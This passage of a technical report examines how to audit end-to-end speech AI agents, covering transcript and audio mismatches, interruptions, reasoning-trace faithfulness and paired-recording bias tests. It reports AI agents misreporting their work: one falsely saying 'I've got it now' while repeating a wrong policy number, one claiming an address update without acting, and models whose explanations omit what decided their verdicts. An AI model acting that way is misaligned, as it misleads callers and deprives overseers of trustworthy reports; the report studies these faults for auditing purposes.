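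Amazon makes a stronger claim. *Handling output events with the bidirectional API*, written for the first version of Nova Sonic, describes the caller's transcript as "the model's understanding of the user's speech". Amazon's technical report presents Nova Sonic as a single architecture for both speech recognition and speech generation, so the same network may well write the transcript and the reply. If so, the transcript is better evidence than OpenAI's, because a failure to pick up the "don't" would be more likely to show in both. It still wouldn't prove that the reply depended on the transcript, because a network can write "don't" in the transcript and fail to use it in the reply. Amazon's page doesn't report how often the two agree.

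Nova Sonic also produces two transcripts of the agent's speech. The first, marked "SPECULATIVE", comes before the audio and previews the planned reply. The second, marked "FINAL", follows the audio and gives what the agent said, sentence by sentence. Amazon's *Event flow sequence* gives the same order for Nova 2 Sonic, the successor launched in December 2025. A firm that stored only the speculative text would have a log of planned replies, some of which the caller never heard.

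### Errors in the caller's transcript

OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), a guide built around an agent that takes insurance claims, gives an example of a transcript that does not match the model's reply. The recogniser wrote "I had otoo accident", while the model replied, correctly, that the caller had had an auto accident. OpenAI suggests getting an out-of-band transcript from the answering model instead, but the model generates that transcript separately, so it is not a record of what happened in the first run.

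"Otoo" isn't a word, so anyone reading the log would notice the mistake. Errors that form a sensible sentence are more dangerous. In *Gemini Live API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer said "My wifi doesn't work" and the transcript read "My wife isn't well". The agent responded to the wifi problem, but an auditor with only the transcript would have concluded that it had ignored a caller's remark about a sick wife. Other developers in the thread reported the same problem with later versions, including Gemini 3.8, and one found that a Chinese sentence could be transcribed in Japanese or Korean. Another thread whose title begins *Gemini Live API* reports that transcripts deteriorate or stop arriving when audio streams continuously for a long time.

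A transcript can also omit speech that the model responded to. *Agent responding to microphone input that did not become part of transcription*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum, describes an agent that was "clearly responding" to background speech, such as a podcast interview, none of which appeared in the transcript. The post includes no recording or log that others could use to check this. If the post is accurate, speech from a caller's television could trigger a cancellation, and the agent would appear from the transcript to have acted for no reason.

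In the cancelled-policy call, an input transcript containing "don't" would show that a recogniser could make out the word in the audio. That would make it less likely that the answering model misheard the word, but wouldn't rule it out. A transcript without "don't" would be even weaker evidence of what the model heard, since the recogniser may have dropped the word.

### Speech missing from the agent's transcript

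The agent's transcript may not match what the agent said, even though the same model generates both the text and the speech. *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a mismatch on 1 June 2026 in an online survey that used gpt-realtime-2 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. A participant in Germany asked for help choosing a protection plan for a device. The agent listed six plans, then offered, unprompted, to cancel the participant's subscription and gave an expiry date that nobody had mentioned. The output transcript ended at the word "I", just before the offer, and the service gave no warning or error. The developer saw this two or three times in about two weeks of testing.

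Developers had described similar faults in earlier models. In *Crazy Hallucinations by Realtime API unrecorded in transcript*, someone testing a phone-ordering system asked for two bratwurst and heard about 30 seconds of speech on race relations in the United States, none of which appeared in the transcript. In *Creepy bug of Realtime API + Function Calling*, the audio switched from Russian to Japanese after the agent had finished speaking the transcribed text. One participant in that thread reported no such nonsense since switching to the June 2025 model version. The 2026 report suggests that the fault, or a similar one, persisted or returned.

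A transcript can show the correct text even when the agent says something else. In *Issue with Mismatch Between Realtime Audio and Transcription Text*, a developer working in Japanese reports that the transcript read "11,000 yen" while the agent said "111,000 yen", and that it made the same mistake every time. The developer partly fixed the problem by instructing the model to write "11 thousand yen". If an insurer's agent misquoted a premium this way, the log would support the insurer's account of the call even though the caller's was correct.

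*Realtime API*, a bug report about calls in December 2025, reports that the transcript contained computer code and data from a role-playing game, which had no connection to the call. The report attributes this text to other customers' sessions, but that claim is unverified, and the model could equally have made the text up.

These are all user reports, and none gives the total number of calls, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The two or three failures with gpt-realtime-2 would be a rate of 4–6% if they occurred in 50 sessions, but 0.04–0.06% if they occurred in 5,000. People also tend to post about calls that go strangely wrong, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to how common the problem is. The *Bug Report* asks OpenAI whether it knows of the fault, whether the text or the audio is the authoritative output, and how to detect when they differ. No reply from OpenAI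 appears in the thread. OpenAI does acknowledge that input transcripts can differ from what the model understood, but gives no error rate.

### Speech the caller never heard

The services generate speech faster than they play it, so when a caller interrupts, several sentences may still be unplayed. On ordinary phone connections and WebRTC, a standard for live audio in browsers, OpenAI's server tracks playback and removes the unplayed part from the conversation. On a WebSocket connection, the deploying firm's software has to stop playback and report how many milliseconds of speech the caller heard.

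When a caller interrupts, OpenAI's service can cut the audio at that point but can't cut the transcript to match because, according to OpenAI, the model lacks the information to align the two precisely. The service removes the text without supplying a shortened version, but the firm using the service may already have logged the full text. Suppose an insurer's voice agent begins, "If you cancel now, you'll lose your no-claims discount. Shall I go ahead?" and the caller says "yes" after "cancel now". The log shows a warning followed by consent, although the caller never heard the warning.

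The model's own record of the conversation can be wrong in the same way. In *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, developers tested older OpenAI models and found that the transcript often kept 5 to 10 seconds of speech that had never played. One developer told the agent to state three facts and interrupted it before it gave the first. The agent resumed with the third. Another interrupted an agent at five as it counted to 50, and the agent later reported having reached the twenties or thirties. The developer who started the thread saw some improvement after a few weeks, but others still had the problem. Newer models may handle interruptions better, and a firm can easily check by repeating the counting test before relying on them.

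After an interruption, Google keeps only what its server had already sent, which can include audio that the insurer's software received but had not played. Google's server also discards any pending tool calls and sends a notice with their IDs. The insurer needs to log these IDs and check them against its policy database, because its software might have cancelled the policy before the notice arrived. Amazon also sends its final transcript after an interruption, but that transcript is in whole sentences, so it may not show where in a sentence the caller interrupted.

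### Keeping the audio that the caller heard

To check the output transcript of the agent's speech, the firm can store the audio that actually played, have an independent recogniser transcribe it, and compare the two transcripts. Where they differ, a person listens to the recording. The independent recogniser will also make mistakes, so a difference does not by itself prove that the log is wrong.

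The firm should record the audio on the phone line, ideally with the caller and the agent on separate channels that share a clock. OpenAI's events are not enough, because the one at the end of a response contains no audio, and the earlier audio chunks may include speech that an interruption cut off before the caller heard it. In the no-claims discount example, a recording of the line would show that the "yes" came before the warning.

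Catching long passages of unlogged speech takes much less work. One developer in *Crazy Hallucinations by Realtime API unrecorded in transcript* noticed that the audio normally stopped soon after the event marking the end of the response, but continued long afterwards when the agent was talking nonsense. A firm could compare the length of the audio with the number of words in the transcript. People speak English at very roughly 150 words a minute, so 30 seconds of speech with a ten-word transcript would stand out. This check would miss a mismatch between "111,000 yen" and "11,000 yen", which take almost the same time to say.

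Some developers oppose adding a recogniser at all. One in the *Gemini Live API* thread argues that it rebuilds the old cascade, with added delay and more parts that can fail, while the firm still pays for a speech-to-speech model. This is a reasonable objection to using a recogniser during a live call, but it is weaker against transcribing recordings overnight, which delays nobody. A firm can also limit the cost by checking only a sample.

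The same method does not work for the caller's speech. A careful second transcript can establish what the caller said, but the firm has no recording of what the model understood to compare it with.

### How many calls to check

A sample gives the firm the rate that the forum posts lack. Suppose output transcripts differ from the audio in a fraction $p$ of all calls. The chance of finding no mismatch in $n$ randomly chosen calls is $(1-p)^n$. To get a 95% upper bound, the firm finds the value of $p$ at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

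$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the firm checks 3,000 calls and finds no mismatch, the bound is 3 divided by 3,000, or about 0.1%. An insurer that handles a million calls a year could still have faulty transcripts for up to about 1,000 of them. One mismatch in the 3,000 calls would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The calculation is valid only if the firm picks calls at random and catches every mismatch in them. If its checks catch only 80%, a clean sample of 3,000 gives a bound of about 0.125%. The average can also hide a group of calls that fail more often. If only 150 of the 3,000 calls contained an interruption, the bound for interrupted calls is 2%, which is far too high to reassure anyone whose dispute depends on an interrupted call. The result applies only to the model version that the firm sampled, so the firm must draw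 a new sample after an update.

The firm also needs to define what counts as a mismatch before the review starts. A missing "um" is harmless, but a changed number, a lost negation or an unlogged promise can decide a dispute. If reviewers choose the definition after seeing the results, they may be tempted to dismiss awkward cases as trivial.

A low rate of faulty transcripts doesn't show that the transcript of a particular call is accurate. If a caller insists that the agent promised to keep her policy and the output transcript contains no such promise, the insurer should listen to the recording rather than answer that only one transcript in a thousand is faulty. People complain when something has gone wrong, so faulty transcripts are probably more common among complaints than among calls in general.

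## What the model itself writes about a call

A model that answers calls writes text when it acts and while it speaks, and it will write more if asked to transcribe the caller or explain itself. Unlike a separate ASR transcript, this text comes from the model that handled the call. Its value as evidence depends mostly on whether the model wrote it during the run that produced the action and whether the action depended on it.

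### Tool calls

Tool calls are the most reliable text the model produces, because the software acts on them. If the insurer's agent sends "cancel policy 15" and the insurer's software carries it out, nobody has to infer what the model decided.

The arguments of a tool call also give some evidence of what the model took from the audio. If a caller holds nine policies and mentions a number only once, a "15" in the tool call almost certainly came from her speech. But adding "don't" to "I want to cancel the policy ending one-five" changes neither the action nor the number mentioned. If the caller says "don't" and the model cancels the policy, the tool call would look the same whether the model missed the word or heard it and cancelled anyway.

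An insurer could add an argument to its cancellation tool that requires the model to quote the caller's request. In the usual format, the tool's name comes before its arguments, so the model would write the quotation after choosing to cancel and might change the wording to match that choice. Requiring the quotation in an earlier, separate tool call would be better. The insurer's software could then block a cancellation if the quotation contained "don't", though the model could still misquote the caller.

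### Text streams

At each step, Moshi's main network condenses the conversation so far into a hidden state $z_s$, and Moshi picks the next token of its text stream from it. A smaller network then picks the eight sound tokens one at a time. Each choice depends on $z_s$ and on the tokens already picked in that step. If $v_{s,1}$ is the text token and $v_{s,2}$ to $v_{s,9}$ are the sound tokens, the probability of the whole step is

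$$p(v_{s,1},\dots,v_{s,9}\mid z_s)=\prod_{k=1}^{9}p(v_{s,k}\mid z_s,\,v_{s,1},\dots,v_{s,k-1})$$

The text token therefore influences the sound, but the sound tokens also depend directly on $z_s$, and nothing forces them to match the text. Défossez and colleagues explain that whichever comes first determines the content. The speech follows the text if the text comes first, as in a synthesiser, but if the sound comes first, the text is a transcript of speech that the model has already chosen. An auditor needs to know which setting a firm used, because text that comes before the sound is only a plan for what the model will say.

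*FLM-Audio* (2025) describes a model that writes each sentence in full, then fills the text stream with waiting tokens until the speech catches up or new input interrupts it. After an interruption, the text can therefore include words the caller never heard. The model can also write text that trails the incoming audio, for tasks such as transcription, so a text stream could in principle include what the caller says as well.

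In Qwen3.5-Omni, too, the speech can differ from the text, because the Talker draws on more than the Thinker's words. Developers measure the mismatch as a word error rate. They transcribe the speech with a recogniser, count the wrong, missing and added words, and express the total as a percentage of the words in the model's text. *TELEVAL* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese speech models, subtracts a similar error rate from 1 to get a consistency score. In *F-Actor* (2026), the rate fell from over 23% to about 7.2% when the developers aligned text and audio word by word and delayed the audio slightly. The reference recordings had a rate of 4.5%, so recogniser errors probably account for much of the 7.2%. Some of the errors came from rare words that the model wrote correctly but mispronounced, which could matter for surnames and drug names.

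The mismatch can grow during a call. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, had a simulated user hold 90 English conversations with each of four open models, aiming for ten minutes each. They found these word error rates between the model's text and its speech:

| Minute of the conversation | Moshi | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | PersonaPlex | Raon-SpeechChat |
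|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5% | 2.4% | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Fifth | 1.8% | 10.1% | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| Eighth | 1.8% | 11.0% | 24.3% | 16.4% |
| Ninth | 6.4% | 12.3% | 32.8% | 53.6% |
| Tenth | Too little data | 15.5% | 97.9% | 98.7% |

Moshi has no figure for the tenth minute because the researchers had already ended 97% of its conversations after it repeatedly failed to respond. The figures for MiniCPM-o 4.5 may be too low because the researchers discarded long endings of its text that it seemed not to have spoken. They did this because the model can write well ahead of its speech, but they acknowledge that it could hide real omissions.

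The rates near 100% mostly reflect a breakdown of the speech. In one late exchange, Raon-SpeechChat's text read "Let me know when Alright" and the recogniser transcribed the audio as "Shyash sh". A caller or anyone who played the recording would notice that. A low rate can hide a more serious error, because a missing "not" counts as only one wrong word.

These are research models tested in casual conversation, and nobody has published a comparable minute-by-minute measurement for the closed services that most firms use. The problem also seems fixable. After Kim and colleagues retrained PersonaPlex and had it store older parts of the conversation in compressed form, its error rate stayed below 14% for twenty minutes.

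Some models write a visible answer as well as speaking one. *Liberating LLM Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) describes such a model and names contradiction between the two answers as a risk. A firm that offers both should therefore not treat the written answer as a transcript of the spoken one. On a set of school maths problems, the model scored 76.8 with writing and 61.3 with speech alone, though this gap doesn't show that the two answers contradicted each other.

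In the cancelled-policy call, the text stream would help most if the reply and the action disagreed. If the model wrote "All right, I'll leave that one in place" but also sent the cancellation, it very probably heard the "don't" and the mistake came later. If it wrote "I've cancelled that for you", the text would be consistent with either a mishearing or a bad decision.

### Out-of-band transcripts

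To get the out-of-band transcript that OpenAI suggests, the firm's software sends a second request to the same model in the same session after the caller finishes a turn. It instructs the model to transcribe the latest turn word for word, including fillers and false starts, and not to answer it. The service returns only text and leaves it out of the conversation, so the transcript cannot affect later replies.

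OpenAI estimates that this costs 3 to 5 times as much as its ordinary transcription service if the model receives only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much if it receives the full conversation. A demonstration with full context cost about 0.7 cents a turn, compared with 0.04 cents for the separate recogniser. These are November 2025 prices. The usage records for the latest-turn demonstration list no audio input, even though the model transcribed audio, so firms should check the estimate against their own bills.

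In an example from the same guide, the out-of-band transcript did not match what the live agent said. A tester gave a policy number, which the transcript correctly recorded as "X007-PX75", but the agent read it back as "E G 0 0 7 - P X 7 5". The tester objected, "No, I said X007-PX75," and the transcript again had the right number. The agent thanked the tester for clarifying, repeated the wrong number and moved on. An auditor who saw only the out-of-band transcript would have concluded that the agent had the right number throughout.

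The disagreement is possible because the out-of-band transcript comes from a new run. In the live run, the model had instructions to collect the details of a claim and keep the conversation going. In the second run, it had instructions to copy every word, along with a description of the policy number format. The model therefore computed new hidden states, and the transcript may not match what it computed in the live run. Even two runs with identical instructions can differ.

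Context can also change the transcript. In one demonstration, a tester spelled out his name and later said it again. The separate recogniser wrote "Minhaj ul Haq", while the out-of-band transcript had the correct "Minhajul Hoque". OpenAI attributes the correct version to the earlier spelling. Using context this way helps when filling in a claim form, but an investigator wants to know what the model got from one particular sentence. In another demonstration, the recogniser wrote "Hello" and the out-of-band transcript read "Hello. How can I help you today?" The extra sentence sounds like something an agent would say, so the model probably continued the conversation despite its instructions.

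A firm should therefore send only the caller's latest turn, which is cheaper and gives better evidence. If the insurer waited until after the cancellation and sent the full conversation, the model's input would include its own reply, "I've cancelled that for you", which could make it more likely to leave the "don't" out of the caller's transcript.

An out-of-band transcript would be evidence, but not proof, of whether the model misheard "don't" in the live call. If the transcript contained the word, it would show that the model could pick it up from the recording when told to copy every word, making a mishearing in the call less likely. If the word was missing, a mishearing would be more likely, because the model had missed it even when transcription was its only task.

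### Text written before the answer

A model can also transcribe the caller in the same run, before it replies. *Chain-of-Thought Training for Open E2E Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025) describes a model that produces a transcript, then a text reply, then speech. This is closer to the record that a cascade keeps, but the model can still use the audio when it writes the reply. The quality of its replies held up even when the transcript contained invented words. The errors may not have mattered to the replies, or the model may have partly bypassed the transcript. If it can bypass the transcript, a correct "don't" in the transcript does not prove that the model took the word into account when it replied.

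Other models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. For a speech model to be faithful, the trace has to reflect the audio, and the answer has to depend on the trace.

Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested both requirements on two open models, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*. They edited the trace and had the model answer from the edited version. Paraphrasing the trace almost never changed the answer. Cutting it short, inserting logical mistakes or replacing it with meaningless filler changed the answer more often as the damage increased. The answers therefore depended on the content of the traces.

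The link between the audio and the trace was weaker. The researchers added noise to the audio or silenced it, and another language model rated how closely the new trace matched the original, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (identical in meaning). On MMAU, a general audio benchmark, Audio Flamingo 3's traces still scored 3.65 when the audio was silent. Qwen2.5-Omni more often reported that it could hear nothing, and its score fell to 2.35 on a test of animal sounds but was still 3.39 on MMAU. When the researchers mixed a voice repeating a wrong answer into the animal recordings, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy fell from about 75% to about 25%.

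A model can write a similar trace by guessing from the wording of the question, so the silent-audio scores don't measure invention directly. *SEABED* (Rajgarhia, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models answered 49.8% of the MMAU questions correctly with the audio silenced. In an insurer's log, a trace based on such a guess would read as an account of what the caller said.

Rajgarhia and colleagues tested newer models on speech from Southeast Asia and checked the reasoning behind 543 answers from each of three models. Among the correct answers, the audio contradicted or did not support the stated reasoning in 8.7% of cases for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 15.0% for GPT-Audio 1.5 and 26.1% for MERaLiON-3-10B, a regional model. A correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to make these judgements and checked only a small subset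 by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The questions were also hard, and reasoning about a clear request in English may be better supported by the audio.

Faithful explanations matter most for firms that assess people, such as the lender whose model might respond to an applicant's accent. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, studied a similar problem in models that judge the quality of speech. They changed the recordings themselves, so they knew what had shifted the verdicts. When five models compared pairs of clips with the same meaning, they chose the one with richer wording about 71% of the time, while human listeners chose it about 55% of the time. At most a few percent of the models' explanations mentioned the richer content. The models also tended to prefer louder clips, but one of them, UniSRM, never mentioned loudness. Four of the models mentioned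 repeated speech more often, in 5.7% to 27.9% of explanations.

Huo and colleagues counted words from fixed lists, so they could have missed indirect descriptions. Loudness also changed only a minority of verdicts, so an explanation that left it out may often have been accurate. Still, the explanations mostly used general terms such as "naturalness" and "prosody", which could refer to almost any cause. A lender that copied its reasons for refusal from such text could send notices that sounded specific but omitted the factor that decided the recommendation.

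Training may explain part of the problem. According to the *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025), most audio models learn to reason from examples written by text models, so they reason about words that stand in for the sound. The report proposes training on reasoning that refers to the sound itself. *Audio-Mind* (2026) instead splits the work into explicit stages and uses outside tools to check details, which makes unsupported assumptions easier to spot. It scored 66.5% for reasoning quality, against 59.6% for Qwen3.5-Omni, but the score partly reflects accuracy because every wrong answer gets zero. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in text-only models on ordinary questions, though less of it in models trained to reason at length.

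Many calls will have no trace, because fast voice modes such as Qwen3.8-Omni's skip written reasoning. If the insurer's agent did write a trace that read "The caller wants to keep policy 15", a later cancellation would look like a bad decision. If the trace read "The caller wants to cancel", the model might have misheard her or misunderstood a sentence it had heard correctly.

### Asking the model what it heard

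When an investigator asks the agent "What did you hear?", the model generates more text. If the session is still open, the model may have the caller's audio in its input, but it also has everything that followed, including its own reply and the cancellation. "I heard you ask to cancel policy 15" could therefore come from the audio or from the record of what the agent did. The wording of the question can also influence the answer. If asked "Didn't I say *don't* cancel?", a model may simply agree and apologise.

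If the session has closed, the firm has to start a new one and supply the recording or the log. The model can only guess what it heard if it receives just the log, and if it receives the recording, it processes the audio afresh, as with an out-of-band transcript. A denial from the model is also weak evidence, because probes can sometimes detect information in hidden states that the model doesn't report.

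Self-reports are still useful in an investigation. If the model repeatedly answers "You said you didn't want to cancel" without being asked a leading question, the investigator has reason to look for a bad decision first. But the insurer should not give the caller the model's answer as the explanation for what happened.

### Reading details back before acting

A firm can avoid much of this uncertainty by having the agent state what it is about to do and wait for the caller to agree. OpenAI includes "Confirm understanding before taking actions" in its sample instructions for voice agents. Its prompt for an example insurance agent requires the agent to repeat the policy number and state every value it asks the caller to confirm.

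An instruction doesn't guarantee this. In the "E G 0 0 7" exchange, the agent read the number back, but after the tester rejected it, the agent falsely claimed "I've got it now" and didn't ask for confirmation again.

The insurer should therefore enforce the confirmation in software:

1. The model sends "cancel policy 15", and the software holds the instruction without carrying it out.
2. The software writes a question from the held instruction, such as "Do you want me to cancel the policy ending one-five?", and plays it in a synthesised or pre-recorded voice.
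3. The caller answers by voice or, more safely, presses a key.
4. The software carries out the held instruction only if she agrees, and discards it if she refuses, says something unclear or doesn't answer.

Writing the question from the held instruction prevents the agent from asking about one policy and cancelling another. Playing it in a separate voice avoids any mismatch between the model's text and its speech. The insurer should keep the recording of the phone line, with the times of the answer and the cancellation, so an auditor can check that the caller heard the whole question before she agreed.

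In the cancelled-policy call, this question would probably have prevented the dispute. The caller would have said "No, I said I *don't* want to cancel", and the software would have discarded the instruction. If the recording instead contained the full question and a clear "yes", the insurer could show that she had agreed to this cancellation before it happened. Whether the model had caught the "don't" in her first sentence would then no longer matter much. Even an accurate self-report written later can't establish her agreement, because it concerns only what the model understood.

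Callers sometimes say "yes" to a read-back out of habit, or to mean "I'm listening", and a negative question such as "So you don't want to cancel?" makes "yes" ambiguous. The extra questions also slow the call, so firms will probably want to reserve them for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. If the caller says no, the recording proves that the agent had proposed the wrong action, but the insurer still won't know whether the model misheard her or decided wrongly.

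The method also works only when the agent is carrying out a request. An applicant can confirm her income, but she has no way to know whether her accent affected a lender's recommendation.

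## Tests that vary the audio and compare the answers

A firm using a closed service can't read the model's hidden states, but it can send the model two recordings that differ in one respect and compare the results. These paired tests can show whether an accent, a tone of voice or a single word changes what the model does. They measure how the model tends to behave, so they are more useful for finding a recurring fault than for explaining one past call.

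### Paired recordings

An insurer could test whether its agent responds to "don't" by recording people saying "I want to cancel the policy ending one-five" and "I don't want to cancel the policy ending one-five". If the agent cancels after the first sentence and keeps the policy after the second, the word changed its decision. A lender could test for the effect of accents by having people with different accents say the same words.

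Both runs need the same model version, instructions, tools, settings and earlier conversation, because small details can affect the answers more than the voice does. Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, played multiple-choice questions to nine models. Reversing the order of the options affected the models' answers more than changing the speaker's accent or sex did.

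The firm should also play each recording several times. If an agent sometimes gives different answers to the same recording, a single difference between its answers to a pair of recordings is weak evidence that the change in audio caused it.

Tests should also check what the agent did, not only what it said. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that told a caller "I've updated your shipping address" without sending a tool call. Even a correct tool call can fail, and *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) points out that some benchmarks never check whether the calls succeed. After each run, the insurer should check its database to see whether the policy is still active.

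Suppose the lender plays each of 200 loan applications to its model in two accents. The model makes the same recommendation for both accents in 180 pairs. In the other 20, it refuses only the first accent 15 times and only the second accent 5 times. If accent made no difference, the model would be equally likely to refuse either accent in these 20 pairs, and a result at least this lopsided would occur about 4% of the time. This calculation, a form of McNemar's test, assumes that the pairs are independent. The lender also needs several speakers for each accent, because with only one, the model might have responded to something else about that person, such as pitch or speed.

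### How synthetic speech can mislead

Synthetic speech makes paired tests easy to create, because a voice-cloning program can produce the same sentence in dozens of voices. But synthetic speech can also cause failures that don't occur with human speech and hide failures that do. *Synthetic Twins* (2026), a study of Turkish speech recognisers, cites earlier work in which synthetic speech raised false alarms in 21% to 34% of cases. It also cites models that were nearly perfect on synthetic audio but did poorly on real recordings. Results can also depend on the synthesiser. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) compares synthetic and human speech and warns that the size of the effect it found is specific to the one synthesiser it used.

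A synthesiser may change more than the tester intended. Tam and Chen (2025), in *MedVoiceBias*, used cloned voices to read 170 patient histories to models, which then recommended for or against surgery. The recordings averaged 42 seconds in older voices and 34 seconds in younger ones. A speech recogniser also had a higher word error rate on the older voices (8.9% against 6.1%). If the models treated the two groups differently, slower speech or less intelligible words could have been the cause.

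Testers can catch some of these problems before the main test. Wei and colleagues transcribed every clip with two recognisers and had people listen to a sample. *Hear2Act* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether tone of voice changes what an assistant does. Listeners heard 100 clips from each of two synthesisers and recovered the intended meaning 92% of the time. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) adds a check on the model, which has to pick the louder or higher-pitched of two versions of the same recording.

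To test one word, the insurer can cut "don't" out of a real recording instead of synthesizing speech. The cut might leave a click or an odd gap, so the insurer should make a similar cut in the other copy, somewhere that doesn't change the meaning. Accents are harder to test with real recordings, because few people can say the same sentence naturally in two accents. A reasonable compromise is to use synthetic voices to look for problems and recordings of real speakers to confirm them.

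### Emotion in the words and in the voice

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested whether models recognise emotion from a speaker's words or from the voice. Their benchmark, LISTEN, contains 7,939 multiple-choice questions about clips that last 3.5 seconds on average. In some clips, actors say neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in an angry or sad voice. In others, the words and voice express the same emotion, or they conflict, as in sarcasm. The rest contain only sounds such as laughter and sighs. Five models answered from the audio alone:

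| Clips | Questions | Accuracy of the five models | Accuracy of always choosing the most common emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 3,428 | 16.5–34.9% | 16.9% |
| Words and voice agree | 3,155 | 30.7–42.4% | 26.5% |
| Words and voice conflict | 381 | 35.8–38.5% | 39.0% |
| No words | 975 | 15.7–22.7% | 32.6% |

On sarcasm and wordless sounds, every model did worse than someone who gave the same answer each time. But that person would need to know which emotion was most common. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated what each model would score if its answers had nothing to do with the clips. If the model chooses emotion $i$ with frequency $p_i$, and that emotion is correct with frequency $q_i$, the expected accuracy is

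$$\sum_i p_i q_i$$

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this came to 12.8% on the clips with neutral words, but the model scored 34.9%, so it must have used the voice to some extent. Chen and colleagues conclude that current models largely "transcribe" rather than "listen". That seems fair if it means that the models rely more on the words than on the voice.

Giving a model the transcript along with the audio can also change its answers. On the neutral sentences, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.8% when it received both, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose to 41.7%. A firm that gives its agent a transcript to get a better record may therefore alter how the agent treats callers.

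LISTEN tests whether a model can name an emotion, but a company with a voice agent on its human-resources line needs to know whether the agent's replies change with the caller's emotion. The company could have actors read the same complaints in calm and upset voices, then ask people who haven't heard the recordings to rate how conciliatory the agent's replies are. If the ratings differ consistently between the calm and upset versions, the company would have good reason to take legal advice on the EU's ban on inferring employees' emotions.

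If a model's answers don't change with the speaker's emotion, the model may have failed to detect the emotion. Tam and Chen found that most models recommended surgery about equally often for happy, sad and whispering voices. But five of the six models named the emotion correctly at most 17% of the time, so Tam and Chen warn against treating the result as evidence of robustness.

A model that fails to name a speaker's trait may still answer differently because of it. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) asked three models to identify speakers' accents. The models were right 19.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. Yet people rated the replies to some accents as less helpful.

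### Accent and sex

Ray and colleagues tested commercial speech services from OpenAI, Google and xAI on simulated customer-service calls. A language model played the caller, a synthesiser spoke its lines, and the researchers checked the database after each call. The services completed these shares of 114 retail tasks, such as returns and cancellations:

| Service | Clear line, American accent | With background noise | With varied accents |
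|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 67% | 60% |
| xAI | 48% | 46% | 30% |
| Google | 45% | 40% | 44% |

OpenAI's 11-point fall with varied accents amounts to about a dozen tasks, so chance could explain some of it. The best score on a clear line was 71% in this run but 68% when Ray and colleagues pooled two runs. Chance is less likely to explain xAI's 18-point fall.

The callers' words also varied, because the simulated caller responded to whatever the agent said, and each synthetic voice had its own speaking style. Ray and colleagues call the accent results "indicative rather than definitive". Mishearing was probably a large part of the problem, since agents often got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out. The figures may also be out of date, since *μ-Bench* (2026) covers newer services, including GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0.

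Tam and Chen gave the models identical patient histories in different voices, and some models' recommendations changed with the voice. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery in 85.3% of cases with young voices and 73.5% with old ones. DeSTA2.5 recommended it more often for male voices than for female ones, by 8 points in the paper's text and about 10 in its table. When the models had to give a diagnosis first, none showed a significant difference by sex, but five of the six still showed one by age. Tam and Chen's statistical test treats the answers as independent, although many came from the same few speakers, so the evidence is probably weaker than the test suggests.

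Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, avoided this problem by using human recordings. They compared men and women using 91 actors who had all recorded the same 12 sentences, and compared accents using 406 non-native English speakers reading the same paragraph. They then reassigned whole speakers to groups at random 10,000 times to see how often chance produced a difference as large as the real one.

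Twelve models performed five tasks, which included suggesting hobbies for the speaker and reviewing the speaker as a job candidate. Lin and colleagues compared how often each answer went to each group. For two groups, their score simplifies to

$$100\times\frac{1}{2}\sum_v \left|P_{\text{women}}(v)-P_{\text{men}}(v)\right|$$

where $P(v)$ is the share of a group that received answer $v$. If a model suggested cooking to 60% of women and 30% of men, and hiking to everyone else, it would score 30.

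The average difference between men and women was 14.0 for hobbies but only 1.9 for job reviews. In the job reviews, five of the 12 models showed a statistically significant difference by sex and one by accent. This is mildly reassuring for employers, but a standard sentence or paragraph gives a model very little to review, so the models may have given nearly everyone the same verdict. Consistent with that explanation, four models had an accent score of exactly zero on this task. A voice would have more room to influence reviews of real interview answers.

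A model can also look fair on one test and not on another. *VoiceBBQ* (2025), which covers social stereotypes, reports that Qwen2-Audio's bias scores hardly changed with the speaker's sex or accent, while LLaMA-Omni's scores did change. But when Lin and colleagues had models write the speaker a short story about an imaginary person, Qwen2-Audio's characters differed more with the speaker's sex than those of any other model tested. A lender therefore needs to test the model on its own loan interviews.

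The result also depends on how a firm scores the replies. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues collected 2,880 replies to questions in six cloned accents. When a language model scored each reply for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 5, accent had no significant overall effect. But when 18 people compared replies side by side, they ranked those given to Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly below those given to US English. Two of the three speech models had transcribed the Eastern European voices more accurately than any others, so mishearing probably wasn't the whole explanation. The study used only one cloned speaker for each combination of accent and sex, so the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of accent from the effects of the speaker or flaws in the synthesis.

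### Comparing a speech model with a matched cascade

A firm can also compare its end-to-end model with a cascade on the same recordings. If the two nearly always give the same answers, the cascade's transcript might serve as a rough substitute for the record that the end-to-end model does not produce.

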